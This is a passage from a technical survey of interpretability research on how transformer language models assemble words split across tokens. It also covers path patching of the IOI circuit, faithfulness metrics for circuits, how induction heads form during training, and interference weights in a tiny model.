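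A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter chose a late layer because most of the computation is done by then, and avoided the last block because it reshapes the state to predict the next token. In Llama 2 7B, their main model, they read the state after block 30, where blocks are numbered from 0 to 31.

Canonicity correlates closely with the model's behaviour. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most probable next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth. Two splits of the same word can fall at opposite ends of the canonicity range. After "ad|vanced", Llama 2 predicts much the same continuations as it does after "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". This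 second split fails even though it follows the word's grammar, perhaps because a single letter could begin so many other words.

A low value does not always mean that the model has lost the word, because, as Busigin and Pinter acknowledge, a model could represent a split word differently from the intact one and still use it. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) gives some reason to expect this. It found that models without instruction tuning understand oddly split text but treat it as misspelt and imitate the supposed mistakes. A split word's state may therefore differ from the intact word's partly because it also encodes the odd spelling.

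### Pairs that separate attention from the MLP

To find out what each module does, Busigin and Pinter paired split words that share one piece. The model reassembles one word in each pair well and the other badly, with canonicities at least 0.30 apart. In 6,409 pairs, the words share their last piece, as in "po|or" (0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). In another 6,254, they share their first, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51).

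The researchers run "err|or", replace one module's output at the position of "or" with its output from "po|or", and let the run continue. They then compare the state after block 30 with that of the single token "poor". The similarity averages about 0.43 without a patch and about 0.95 in the run that supplies the patch, so a patch can close the gap between these values. A successful patch makes the run produce "poor" rather than repairing "error". It shows which module carries the information needed to build a word, but not why "err|or" fails.

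When two words share their last piece, the embedding at the last position is the same in both runs, so any difference there must have arrived through attention. Patching the attention output of block 1 closed 53 percent of the gap, more than any other single module. The most effective MLP patch, at block 2, closed 28 percent. Patching block 0's attention output had no effect, even though the architecture lets its heads attend from "or" to "po". In Llama 2, those heads evidently pass on little that helps to build the word.

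When two words share their first piece, block 1's attention has nearly the same information to bring from "fo" in both runs. Its output could still differ, because "lder" and "od" produce different queries and might direct attention elsewhere. Busigin and Pinter measured an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the two outputs, compared with 0.74 for words with different first pieces. Patching in such a similar vector should change very little, and it closed 1 percent of the gap. Patching the MLP output of block 1 closed 53 percent. They conclude that attention first brings a signal from the first piece, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece.

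The evidence for the MLP's step is less direct. A patch from "fo|lder" transfers what the MLP computed from both pieces together, but also anything it computed from "lder" alone. If the MLP only added information about "lder", later layers could combine that information with the signal from "fo" to produce "folder". It counts against this explanation that MLP0 also processes the last piece, yet block 1's MLP output was the only one whose patch reconstructed the word to a meaningful degree. A direct test would patch in the MLP output from another word with the same ending, such as "ho|lder". If that patch moved the run towards "folder" just as far, the output would mainly carry the identity of the last piece.

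Both patches changed the model's predictions as well as its hidden states. The attention patch raised the share of runs whose top predicted next token matched the one for the intact source word from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, and the MLP patch raised it from 1.9 to 26.8 percent. Patches from an unrelated word raised it by at most 1 percentage point.

Attention reads earlier tokens in all text, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". No single token exists for "the cat", so for this comparison they scored both split words and ordinary sequences against the final state of the run that supplied the patch. The patch closed 50.8 percent of the gap for split words and 6.2 percent for ordinary sequences, so the effect is much stronger within a word than between two words that need no combining. A name such as "Neil Young" would be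 a useful intermediate case, since its two words form a unit.

### The signal from the first piece

Three heads of block 1 account for most of the attention effect. Patching head 1.27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, and patching heads 1.24 and 1.28 together closed 7 percent. Patching all three closed 39 percent, well above the 24 percent that the two separate effects add up to, so the heads behave somewhat like an AND.

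Busigin and Pinter traced the effect to the value vectors at the first piece, which carry the content that the heads copy from it. Patching queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect. The design largely explains this for the queries, because they come from the last piece, which the two words share.

The vectors that the three heads write have an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This means only about 0.3 percent of a vector's squared length lies along the word's direction. Even so, the size of this component predicts fairly well which splits will succeed, with a rank correlation of 0.52. However, the signal is not a general mark of success, because attention brings almost the same vector from "fo" to "lder" as to "od", and the model gets only one of those words right.

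### Whether the MLP looks words up

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) proposes that in detokenization, attention first gathers a word's pieces at its last token, and the MLPs then retrieve the whole word from an inner lexicon. This proposal treats MLPs as key-value memories, a view that also underlies the editing method ROME.

Busigin and Pinter agree about the order of the two steps but dispute the retrieval. When they set the MLP output of block 1 to zero at the last piece, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing any MLP after block 3 left it above 0.93. They then multiplied block 1's MLP output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from α = 0 to α = 1, then declined. They argue that this smooth curve rules out a lookup, which would produce a threshold or a step.

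This inference doesn't hold, because the experiment scales what the MLP has already produced. Suppose that the MLP is a perfect lookup table. The state before it is (1, 0), the entry it retrieves is (0, 1), and the whole word points in the direction (1, 1). With the entry scaled by α, the state is (1, α), and its similarity to the word is

(1 + α) / (√2 · √(1 + α²))

This gives 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at α = 0.5, 1 at α = 1 and 0.95 at α = 2. The curve is smooth and peaks at α = 1, as in the experiment, even though the retrieval is all or nothing. To detect a step, a researcher would have to scale the attention signal that enters the MLP and check whether the MLP's output changes gradually or jumps.

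The evidence for retrieval also has a weakness. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then searched the suffix position for MLP outputs closer to the embedding of "eating" than to any other token's. They set those outputs to zero, which affected about 5 percent of the layers for each word. The share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect. But they chose the outputs with the same decoding method they used to measure the result, and removing vectors that point towards a word's embedding is bound to leave the state less aligned with it.

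Kaplan and colleagues avoided this circularity in a further test. They split the names of countries into pieces and asked the model for their capitals. The model answered 88 percent correctly with the names split, 74 percent when they also removed MLP outputs at random, and 41 percent when they instead removed the MLP outputs that decoded as the country's name. The model therefore uses what those MLPs add. The experiment can't show whether the MLPs retrieve a stored word or compute it from the pieces, because the model would use their outputs in either case.

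The two positions may also be more similar than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues describe a soft lexicon that builds a word from several vectors and may store it in more than one layer. They contrast this with a key-value dictionary, which a step in the scaling curve would have supported.

### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter extended the experiment to words in up to six pieces, using pairs such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion" that differ only in the first piece. They patched the full hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time. For words in two pieces, the patch closed 80 percent of the gap from block 2 onwards. It reached that level at block 5 for words in three pieces, and just one block later, at block 6, for words in six pieces.

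Distance matters as well as length. When three-piece words differed in the middle piece, the patch reached 80 percent at block 3, two blocks earlier than when they differed in the first.

The middle pieces of a word help pass the signal from the first piece to the last. In the run on "part|ic|ipa|tion", the researchers replaced the state at "ic" or "ipa" with its counterpart from "ant|ic|ipa|tion". The tokens at these positions are the same in both words, so their states can differ only in information from the first piece. Each replacement lowered canonicity at the last piece, but only within a window of two or three blocks. The window began about one block later for each position further along the word, as it would if the signal moved from piece to piece.

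Replacing all the intermediate states together reduced canonicity by up to 9 percent in words of three pieces and 21 percent in words of five. In the longer words, the joint drop was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops, so the intermediate positions partly compensate for one another. This behavior is closer to an OR than an AND, so corrupting one position at a time would understate the importance of the relays.

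### Position encodings and the depth of the process

The same division between attention and MLP appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the depth varied greatly. The table covers words of two, three and four pieces that differ in the first piece. It shows how much of the gap is closed by swapping the full state at the last piece after block 1, and the first block at which this swap closes at least 80 percent of the gap.

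| Model (number of blocks) | Position encoding | Closed after block 1, two pieces | 80% block: two pieces | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B (28) | Rotary | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M (24) | Rotary | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | Rotary | 62.2% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B (32) | Rotary | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B (16) | Rotary | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B (26) | Rotary | 51.9% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
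| BLOOM 7B1 (30) | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B (24) | Learned | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B (32) | Learned | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B (24) | Learned | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large (36) | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

These figures measure when information about the first piece arrives at the last position. They don't show when the model finishes combining the pieces, because the blocks above the patch run as usual and can still combine them. In GPT-J and Pythia, which run a block's attention and MLP in parallel, moving the information and then combining the pieces takes at least two blocks.

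Models with rotary encodings gather the pieces early, while models that learn a separate vector for each position do so much later. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and falls between the two groups. Size, depth, training data and tokenizer do not divide the models in the same way. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encodings and ALiBi give an attention head direct access to relative distance, so it can select the previous token immediately. A model with learned positions would first have to work out the distance from two absolute positions. They have not tested this explanation, and the twelve models come from eight families that differ in many ways. Training two models that differed only in position encoding would be a better test.

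Evidence from GPT-2's weights complicates the explanation. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the attention of block 0 in GPT-2 small without running the model. With e for the token embedding and p for GPT-2's position vector, the attention score from position i to position j is

sᵢⱼ = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / σⱼ

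Here W combines the head's query and key matrices, b comes from the query's bias, and σ is the scale by which the model normalises each input. Multiplying this out gives six terms that can be studied separately.

The term that contains only the two tokens, eᵢWeⱼᵀ, shows which tokens a head links. For "iens", head 0.7 gives the two highest scores in the vocabulary to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues tested how well the term separates tokens that often precede a given token from those that do not. Head 0.7 scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 0.1 scored 0.40, because it mostly gives high scores to tokens identical to the current one.

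Of the two terms that contain only positions, one rises steadily with position and the other undulates. Together they concentrate attention on the most recent tokens. GPT-2 small therefore has a head in block 0 that favours nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word. The presence of such a head so early suggests that relative distance is not the obstacle in learned-position models. Yet in GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the full state after block 1 closes only 2.3 percent of the gap.

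Both findings could be true. Kamoda and colleagues studied a smaller model, and a head can attend to the right token without passing on anything that later layers use to build the word. Input length may also matter. Kamoda and colleagues also found that the first position in GPT-2 can attract a lot of attention, but that nearby tokens outweigh it as the text grows longer. The patching experiments used only a start-of-text token and one split word, so the first position might still have drawn attention away from the word's earlier piece. Repeating the experiments in the middle of a sentence would show whether GPT-2 is really so slow to build the word.

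The difference between models is also relevant to causal tracing, where restoring a subject's last token worked best around block 15 in GPT-2 XL. According to the table, that model takes until block 14 to gather three pieces of a word and until block 17 to gather four. If names behave like split words, this early site is as deep as block 15 partly because GPT-2 XL takes so many blocks to assemble the name.

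### Decoded words and erased tokens

Other methods show whole words emerging later than block 1. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words at random and checked, layer by layer, whether the state at the last piece was closer to the word's own embedding than to any other. In Llama 2 7B, this match became common from layer 8 and peaked at over 80 percent around layer 15. These results are consistent with the patching results because a patch at block 2 succeeds once the state contains enough information for the remaining blocks to build the word, whereas this decoding method works only when the state resembles the word's embedding.

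The attention weights match the patching results more directly. In Llama 2 7B, the last token of a two-token word attended to the preceding token more strongly than a single-token word did in blocks 1 and 2, and less strongly in block 0 and blocks 3 to 17. Kaplan and colleagues measured this on 5,571 words in running text, so block 1's role in the process is not limited to words that researchers split by hand.

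By the middle layers, the model also distinguishes words from meaningless strings of the same kinds of pieces. A nearest-neighbour classifier applied to the last token's state was correct 89 percent of the time at layer 13, but only 61 percent of the time when applied to the token before it. Familiar sequences of pieces would help the classifier at both positions, so the difference suggests that the model responds to the completed word.

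As a representation of the whole word emerges, its individual tokens become harder to decode. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at the same position or a nearby one. The probes still worked at most tokens after the early layers, but at the last token of a split word, their accuracy fell sharply in those layers for both the current token and the preceding ones. The same happened at the last token of names such as "Neil Young", which suggests that the early layers treat names much as they treat split words.

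Feucht and colleagues turned this into a score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q. Let δ(t, i) be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. The score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where t runs from p to q and i is −2 or −1. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if the token at t + i belongs to the sequence and −1 if it does not, so forgetting counts in favour of a sequence only when the forgotten token is part of it. In Wikipedia articles, 44.9 percent of the sequences that the method picked out in Llama 2 were split words or names. But it found fewer than 2 percent of the split words in the text, and in Llama 3 only about 5 percent of the sequences were words or names.

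Probe results alone can't establish "erasure." The probes were trained on tokens of every kind, and a state that represents a whole word may hold the word's pieces in a form they can't detect. A causal test would restore the supposedly erased direction and check whether the output changes. Busigin and Pinter provide related evidence by patching the state of the first piece instead. In rotary models, this has little effect after the first few blocks, so by then the last position already has the information it needs.

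Early layers may concentrate on nearby tokens in all text, not just within words. Researchers can test this by cutting a prompt down to its last few tokens and comparing the final token's hidden states with those from the full prompt. They first subtract the average hidden state, because all states share a large common part that would make any two look alike. With five tokens left, the states are much more similar to the originals in the early layers than in later ones, but they are never identical, and the similarity declines gradually over roughly the first ten layers. Keeping only the current token reduces the similarity far more, even at the output of block 0.

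Block 0 therefore already uses neighbouring tokens in these tests, but patching its attention output made no difference to split words in Llama 2. The tests measure different things, since a neighbour can change a state without changing which word the model later builds. In the truncation results, the curves for five and ten remaining tokens fall together. This would happen if every early layer used both near and distant tokens but the near ones mattered more, so the results don't show that each layer has its own range.

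### Words without a single token

Busigin and Pinter could study only English words that also exist as one token, because measuring canonicity requires a run with the one-token version. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no one-token version, and these are the words a model most often has to assemble from several tokens. Results from artificially split words may not carry over to them, since the model has learned a single embedding for "poor" but never had one for "northeastern".

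Kaplan and colleagues studied naturally split words with an intervention that needs no reference. They took the hidden state at a word's last token and used it in place of a token embedding in a new prompt to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B produced the whole word 64 percent of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. The early layers can thus combine a word's pieces into a usable representation even when the word has no entry in the embedding table. For 22.6 percent of the words, however, no layer's state worked. The model may not have assembled these words, or it may represent them in a form that works only in later layers.

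In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to fourteen languages, some of them in non-Latin scripts, and found that models often build a word through intermediate stages. When the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", the state at "ay" already decodes as "Lay" in the first layer, and the state at "la" decodes as "Layla" in the fifth. This matches the relays in longer English words. However, the method depends on the quality of the hidden states, and the word vectors derived from them worked poorly in languages that the model does not officially support.

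Feeding a model single characters is a more extreme test. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models questions split into single characters and blocked attention between characters of the same word. Blocking it from the early layers upwards greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it only in later layers reduced accuracy much less. Blocking it in only the first five layers meant that fewer of the original words could be decoded from the hidden states at any depth. These results support the role of early-layer attention in newer models and with far smaller pieces of words.

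In the same study, Yang and colleagues removed the direction of the recovered word from the states of its characters at every layer from a chosen one to the top. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. They conclude that the models need the recovered words. However, the amount recovered does not explain the differences between models. On one set of science questions, at most 53.8 percent of the words were decodable in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy with character input. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figure was 69.9 percent, yet accuracy fell by 35.8 points. Either the decoding misses many words in Qwen or the model can answer without them.

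The practical effect of unusual splits depends on the language. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4 percent of their performance on randomly split text across 20 benchmarks. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this robustness varies widely between languages, models and tasks, and links it to how finely the tokenizer divides each language. For example, the Qwen3 tokenizer that Mehta and colleagues examined uses about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia as for its English equivalent. A process that needs five or six blocks for an English word in six pieces may need many more in Odia, but nobody has yet run the matched-pair experiment on a language split this finely.

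## Intervening on early attention heads and the paths they feed

Patching head 1.27 in Llama 2 showed that the head helps assemble a split word, but not which later module uses the vector it writes. Every module above block 1 can read that vector from the residual stream, and an ordinary patch changes it for all of them. To find a circuit's connections as well as its components, a researcher has to change the vector for only one later module.

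### Path patching

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, head A affects the output only through another head, B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B also takes input from A and boosts or partly cancels A's signal.

Suppose that A writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the clean output is 3. In the first structure, B triples A's value and passes it to the output. In the second, A adds its own value to the output and B adds twice that value. Noising A lowers the output from 3 to 0 in both. But if the researcher holds B at its clean value and passes the change in A only to the output, the output stays at 3 in the first structure and falls to 2 in the second.

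Wang and colleagues introduced a procedure for this, path patching, in their study of indirect object identification. It tests the link from one head, the sender, to a receiver, which is either the final state of the residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs recompute.
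3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt one last time, overwriting only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything above it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The new prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Path patching with this prompt is therefore a form of noising, and a link matters if patching it lowers the logit difference.

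Because the MLPs recompute in the second step, a link counted as direct may still pass through them. For example, eight MLPs lie between head 0.1 and head 8.6, and any of them could transform the signal.

### The early heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked down. Path patching to the final state identified the Name Movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Patching to the Name Movers' queries then identified the S-Inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These attend from the last token to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51, so the next step was to find what had been added at that position by earlier heads. The search through the S-Inhibition heads' values and keys, and then through the keys of the induction heads it turned up, led to the bottom of the network:

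| Heads | Where they attend | What they write | Which heads use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 3.0 (duplicate token) | From the second "John" to the first | Where the first "John" is | S-Inhibition heads, in their values |
| 0.10 (fuzzy duplicate token) | The same, but less sharply | Probably the same signal | S-Inhibition heads, in their keys |
| 2.2 and 4.11 (previous token) | From the word after the first "John" back to it | The name "John" | Induction heads, in their keys |
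| 5.5 and 6.9 (induction) | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Where the first "John" is | S-Inhibition heads, in their values |

Two other heads, 5.8 and 5.9, behave like weaker induction heads and act through the S-Inhibition heads' keys. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect those keys, but their effect through that path works against the right answer. An ordinary patch would have measured only the net effect of each head's helpful and harmful paths.

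To test these roles outside the task, the team ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to a token's earlier copy. Head 0.10, whose restoration seemed to hurt the answer under noise, did not stand out. On ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier mention.

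The S-Inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated, where it first occurred, or both. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. With random names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the same names but the first two exchanged, it fell to −0.99. All six combinations they tried roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

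Here p is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed. Similarly, t is 1 if the name is right, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. Position information therefore matters more than the identity of the name.

They then patched the duplicate token and induction heads instead. Changing the position information there caused at least 88 percent of the drop that the same change caused at the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions caused less than 8 percent of that drop. The earlier heads evidently supply the position, and the S-Inhibition heads presumably get the name from the second "John" itself. This experiment separates position information from name information, which the layer-by-layer sweep moved together. The team said they lacked the time to examine the weights and confirm that the duplicate token heads copy position information.

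Knockouts within the circuit show how much these heads overlap. The circuit on its own gives a logit difference of 3.10. Removing all the duplicate token heads lowers this to 0.60, and restoring only head 0.1, 0.10 or 3.0 raises it to 1.90, 1.66 or 1.05, respectively. Head 0.10 contributes more than head 3.0 here, although head 0.10 failed the test on random tokens. Removing only the two previous-token heads from the circuit gives 1.31. The two groups feed the same position signal through separate routes, but neither route can fully replace the other.

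If the circuit makes the model reject whichever name is repeated, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John instead lowered the figure to 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the increase.

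### How well the circuit reproduces the model

The full circuit has 26 heads, each at particular token positions, which together make up 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating all the other pairs. The logit difference was then 3.10, or 87 percent of the intact model's 3.56. Researchers call this measure faithfulness.

An incomplete circuit can still score well. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer, came within 0.1 of the intact model. The team therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when the team removed a random set of heads or a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the results differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect. The paper lists four of these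 sets, and each includes head 2.2 or 4.11, so the circuit may be missing something about how the model uses its previous-token heads.

An average can also hide errors that cancel. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Across prompts, the middle half of the faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

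Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Both average 3, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100 percent. Scoring each prompt separately gives 80 and 200 percent, which average 140 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the separate scores.

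Other choices also affected the score. Replacing activations with those from a single three-name sentence instead of the mean lowered it, as did ignoring the circuit's token positions. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

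Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One head in block 1 uses the embeddings only for their position information. That information is the same in every input, so replacing the embeddings' contribution with that from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information and makes the same connection essential. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

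The task does not require 26 heads either. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), small models trained only on this task solved it with two heads, one that combined the signals from the names and one that suppressed the wrong name. GPT-2 small uses the larger circuit, whose heads it also uses for other text. Researchers still treat the published roles of these heads as a reference. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used them to test a theory of self-repair on heads that its authors had not selected themselves.

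### The induction circuit

The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit are half of a more general mechanism. When token A is followed by B and later appears again, a model can predict B by looking up what followed A the first time. For example, GPT-2 assigns "athan" a much higher probability after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than it would without the earlier "Nathan".

Predicting that a second token A will be followed by B, as the first was, takes two attention heads in different blocks. At the position of B, the earlier head attends to the previous token and records that it was A. When A occurs again, the later head, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and copies B to the output.

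In symbols, let e_A and e_B be the embeddings of the two tokens, and let the matrix P describe what the previous-token head copies. Leaving out positions and normalisation, the state at B after block 0 is

h_B(1) = e_B + P e_A

With query and key matrices Q and K, the induction head's attention score from the second A to B then contains the term

(Q e_A) · (K P e_A)

The same token appears on both sides, so the model can learn matrices that make this term large for any A. A head in block 0 cannot do this, because its key at B contains no information about the token before it.

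In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested how far this account explains a real two-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on web text. Its head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. The team extended path patching to many paths at once by treating each path from input to output as if it had its own copy of the text. They gave the real text to paths in the hypothesis and a random text to the other paths into the induction heads. A hypothesis scores 100 percent if the loss at every token is unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than giving the induction heads random text on every path.

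When head 0.0 was the only block 0 head that could affect the keys, the score was 53 percent. The induction heads therefore depend heavily, but not solely, on head 0.0. When the queries and values also had to come directly from the token embeddings, as in the simple account, the score fell to 28 percent.

Part of the shortfall came from block 0 heads that attend to the current token and pass on a transformed copy of it. Allowing these copies raised the score from 49 to 73 percent for queries and from 64 to 86 percent for values. In a model without MLPs, such heads may perform some of the functions of MLP0 in GPT-2. Matching on several recent tokens explained a little more of the shortfall. Head 1.5 also copied some tokens because they tend to recur, regardless of what came before them. With paths for all three effects, the score reached 73.5 percent. The online post *causal scrubbing results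 on induction heads* likewise reports that induction heads in a small model draw on more than the embeddings and previous-token heads.

These scores measure whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If five heads always promote the same answer, a hypothesis that includes only three of them can score 100 percent.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated the two ways block 0 can affect an induction head. They trained a two-layer model without MLPs on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers for their labels. The correct continuation is the label that followed the first A, here 0. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise them.

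The team removed heads from block 0 while holding either the attention patterns or the value vectors of block 1 at their normal settings. The table gives the model's accuracy, which was 99.99 percent with nothing removed:

| Heads removed from block 0 | Block 1 attention held | Block 1 values held |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

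Removing the previous-token heads does almost no harm as long as the induction heads still attend to the right place. The previous-token heads therefore matter because they direct the induction heads' attention, as the simple account predicts. The other five heads matter because they affect what the induction heads copy, which that account leaves out.

When the researchers removed the previous-token heads one at a time, only one of the three seemed important. Keeping just one head in each block showed that the other two also mattered. Removing them individually had not revealed this because each head could partly replace the others.

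### Fixing a head's attention during training

Induction heads tend to appear suddenly. In Singh and colleagues' model, the loss first settled near log 2, which is the loss from guessing between the two labels in the sequence. It then dropped almost to zero. One possible reason for the delay is that the induction head can't learn its part until a previous-token head exists.

To test this, the team set one block 0 head to attend entirely to the previous token from the first step of training, and let everything else learn as usual. They call this clamping. They also clamped other steps, in a model with only one active head in block 1:

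| Fixed throughout training | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A long plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One block 0 head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the induction head needs from block 0 | A plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the chosen label to the output | A short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
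| Block 0 and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
| The induction head's attention to the right label | A smooth decline with no plateau |

Giving the model a perfect previous-token pattern only moved the drop slightly earlier or later, depending on which head was clamped. Clamping every head in block 0 this way severely slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads were needed to help with copying. So learning to attend to the previous token doesn't hold the model back. The clamp on all of block 0 had a larger effect, but it also made the task easier by keeping the information for matching separate from the information for copying, instead of adding them together in the residual stream.

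Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop comes from three parts that have to develop together: block 0's record of the previous token, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. A simple model shows why this would cause a plateau. Suppose that a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts and that the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then changes a at a rate proportional to

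(1 − abc) bc

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because improving one part achieves little while the other two are weak. If b and c are fixed at 1, the rate is 0.9 and the loss declines smoothly from the start.

The clamps also explain why harder data delays the drop. The matching step took longer to learn with more kinds of character but copying did not, while more labels slowed the learning of copying but not of matching.

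Patching a finished model can't reveal any of this, because by then all three parts work. Patching saved copies from different stages of training reveals more but can still mislead. When the team corrected the induction head's attention in each saved copy, the loss still dropped suddenly, but it declined smoothly when they clamped the attention to the correct pattern throughout training. In the saved copies, a faulty matching step had held back the copying step as it developed, and only clamping shows how copying develops without that obstacle.

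Training-time interventions can also show that components that seem redundant in a finished model helped it learn. Removing any one block 1 head from the finished model reduced accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. When the team trained the model with only one of those heads, it still learned the task, but more slowly.

Clamping changes the training run, so it can show that a missing part can delay learning, but not the order in which the parts develop without clamping. When the researchers froze block 0 at weights from a finished model, block 1 learned much faster if the new model had started from the same random weights as the finished one. Otherwise, block 1 had to learn which directions of the residual stream the frozen heads used. For this reason, the main experiments fix activations instead of weights.

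### Whether an effective path helps the model predict

Path patching measures whether a connection changes the output, but not whether that change improves the model's predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) measures both in a one-layer transformer. It rewrites the model as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and output logits.

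The model can't set all of these connections independently, because they share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. For example, the direct path from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions" more than that of any other token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is probably a side effect of others that the model needs.

For each connection, Turner and colleagues estimated its effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss. If a connection adds an amount x to the logit of token j, and the model gives j a probability of p, removing it changes the loss by

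log(1 − p(1 − e^(−x))) + x · [j is the correct next token]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. For "utions" after "IN", the second term is always 0 and x is positive, so removing the connection can only lower the loss. But the gain is tiny when other paths already make the word improbable. With x = 3 and p = 0.001, it is about 0.001 nats. The connection is large, harmful and almost irrelevant.

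In a sample of 1,111 connections, the vast majority of the most effective ones were helpful. Within each type, the most helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful connections were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness, so a modest effect on the output is weak evidence of whether a path is useful. In a larger sample, the total harm was about 8 percent of the total help. Many connections had little effect either way, and removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

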